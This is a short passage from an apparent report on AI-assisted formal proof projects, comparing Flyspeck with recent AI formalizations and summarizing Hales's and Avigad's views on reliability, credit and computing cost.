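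Hales had a different solution in mind in 2022. The retrospective on Flyspeck proposed a controlled natural language, a restricted form of mathematical English that a program could translate into formal text. AI systems can work from ordinary papers, so authors do not have to learn a restricted language, but the AI translations are less predictable. Most of Hales's article is about whether Lean and AI-written proofs are reliable, which Hales cares about more than speed.

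Others have compared the old and new projects with fewer distinctions. Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, describes Flyspeck's work from 2003 to 2014 and then Claude's 11 days. The first period is about 380 times as long as the second. Bailey does not calculate this ratio, and mentions that proof-checking software had advanced considerably in between.

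Avigad is more critical. He objects to presenting dimension 8 as a success for AI alone. This objection means that 845 can't be used as a measure of what AI did, but it applies less strongly to dimension 24. He also objects that Math, Inc. threw "computational resources at the project to obtain a splashy result". The low cost of other formalizations weakens this objection in general, but only Math, Inc. can answer it for Gauss, by publishing how much computing the two runs used.

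In October, Avigad and colleagues questioned whether speed is the right goal. They support formalizing mathematics on a large scale, but think doing it badly would probably cause "lasting damage".
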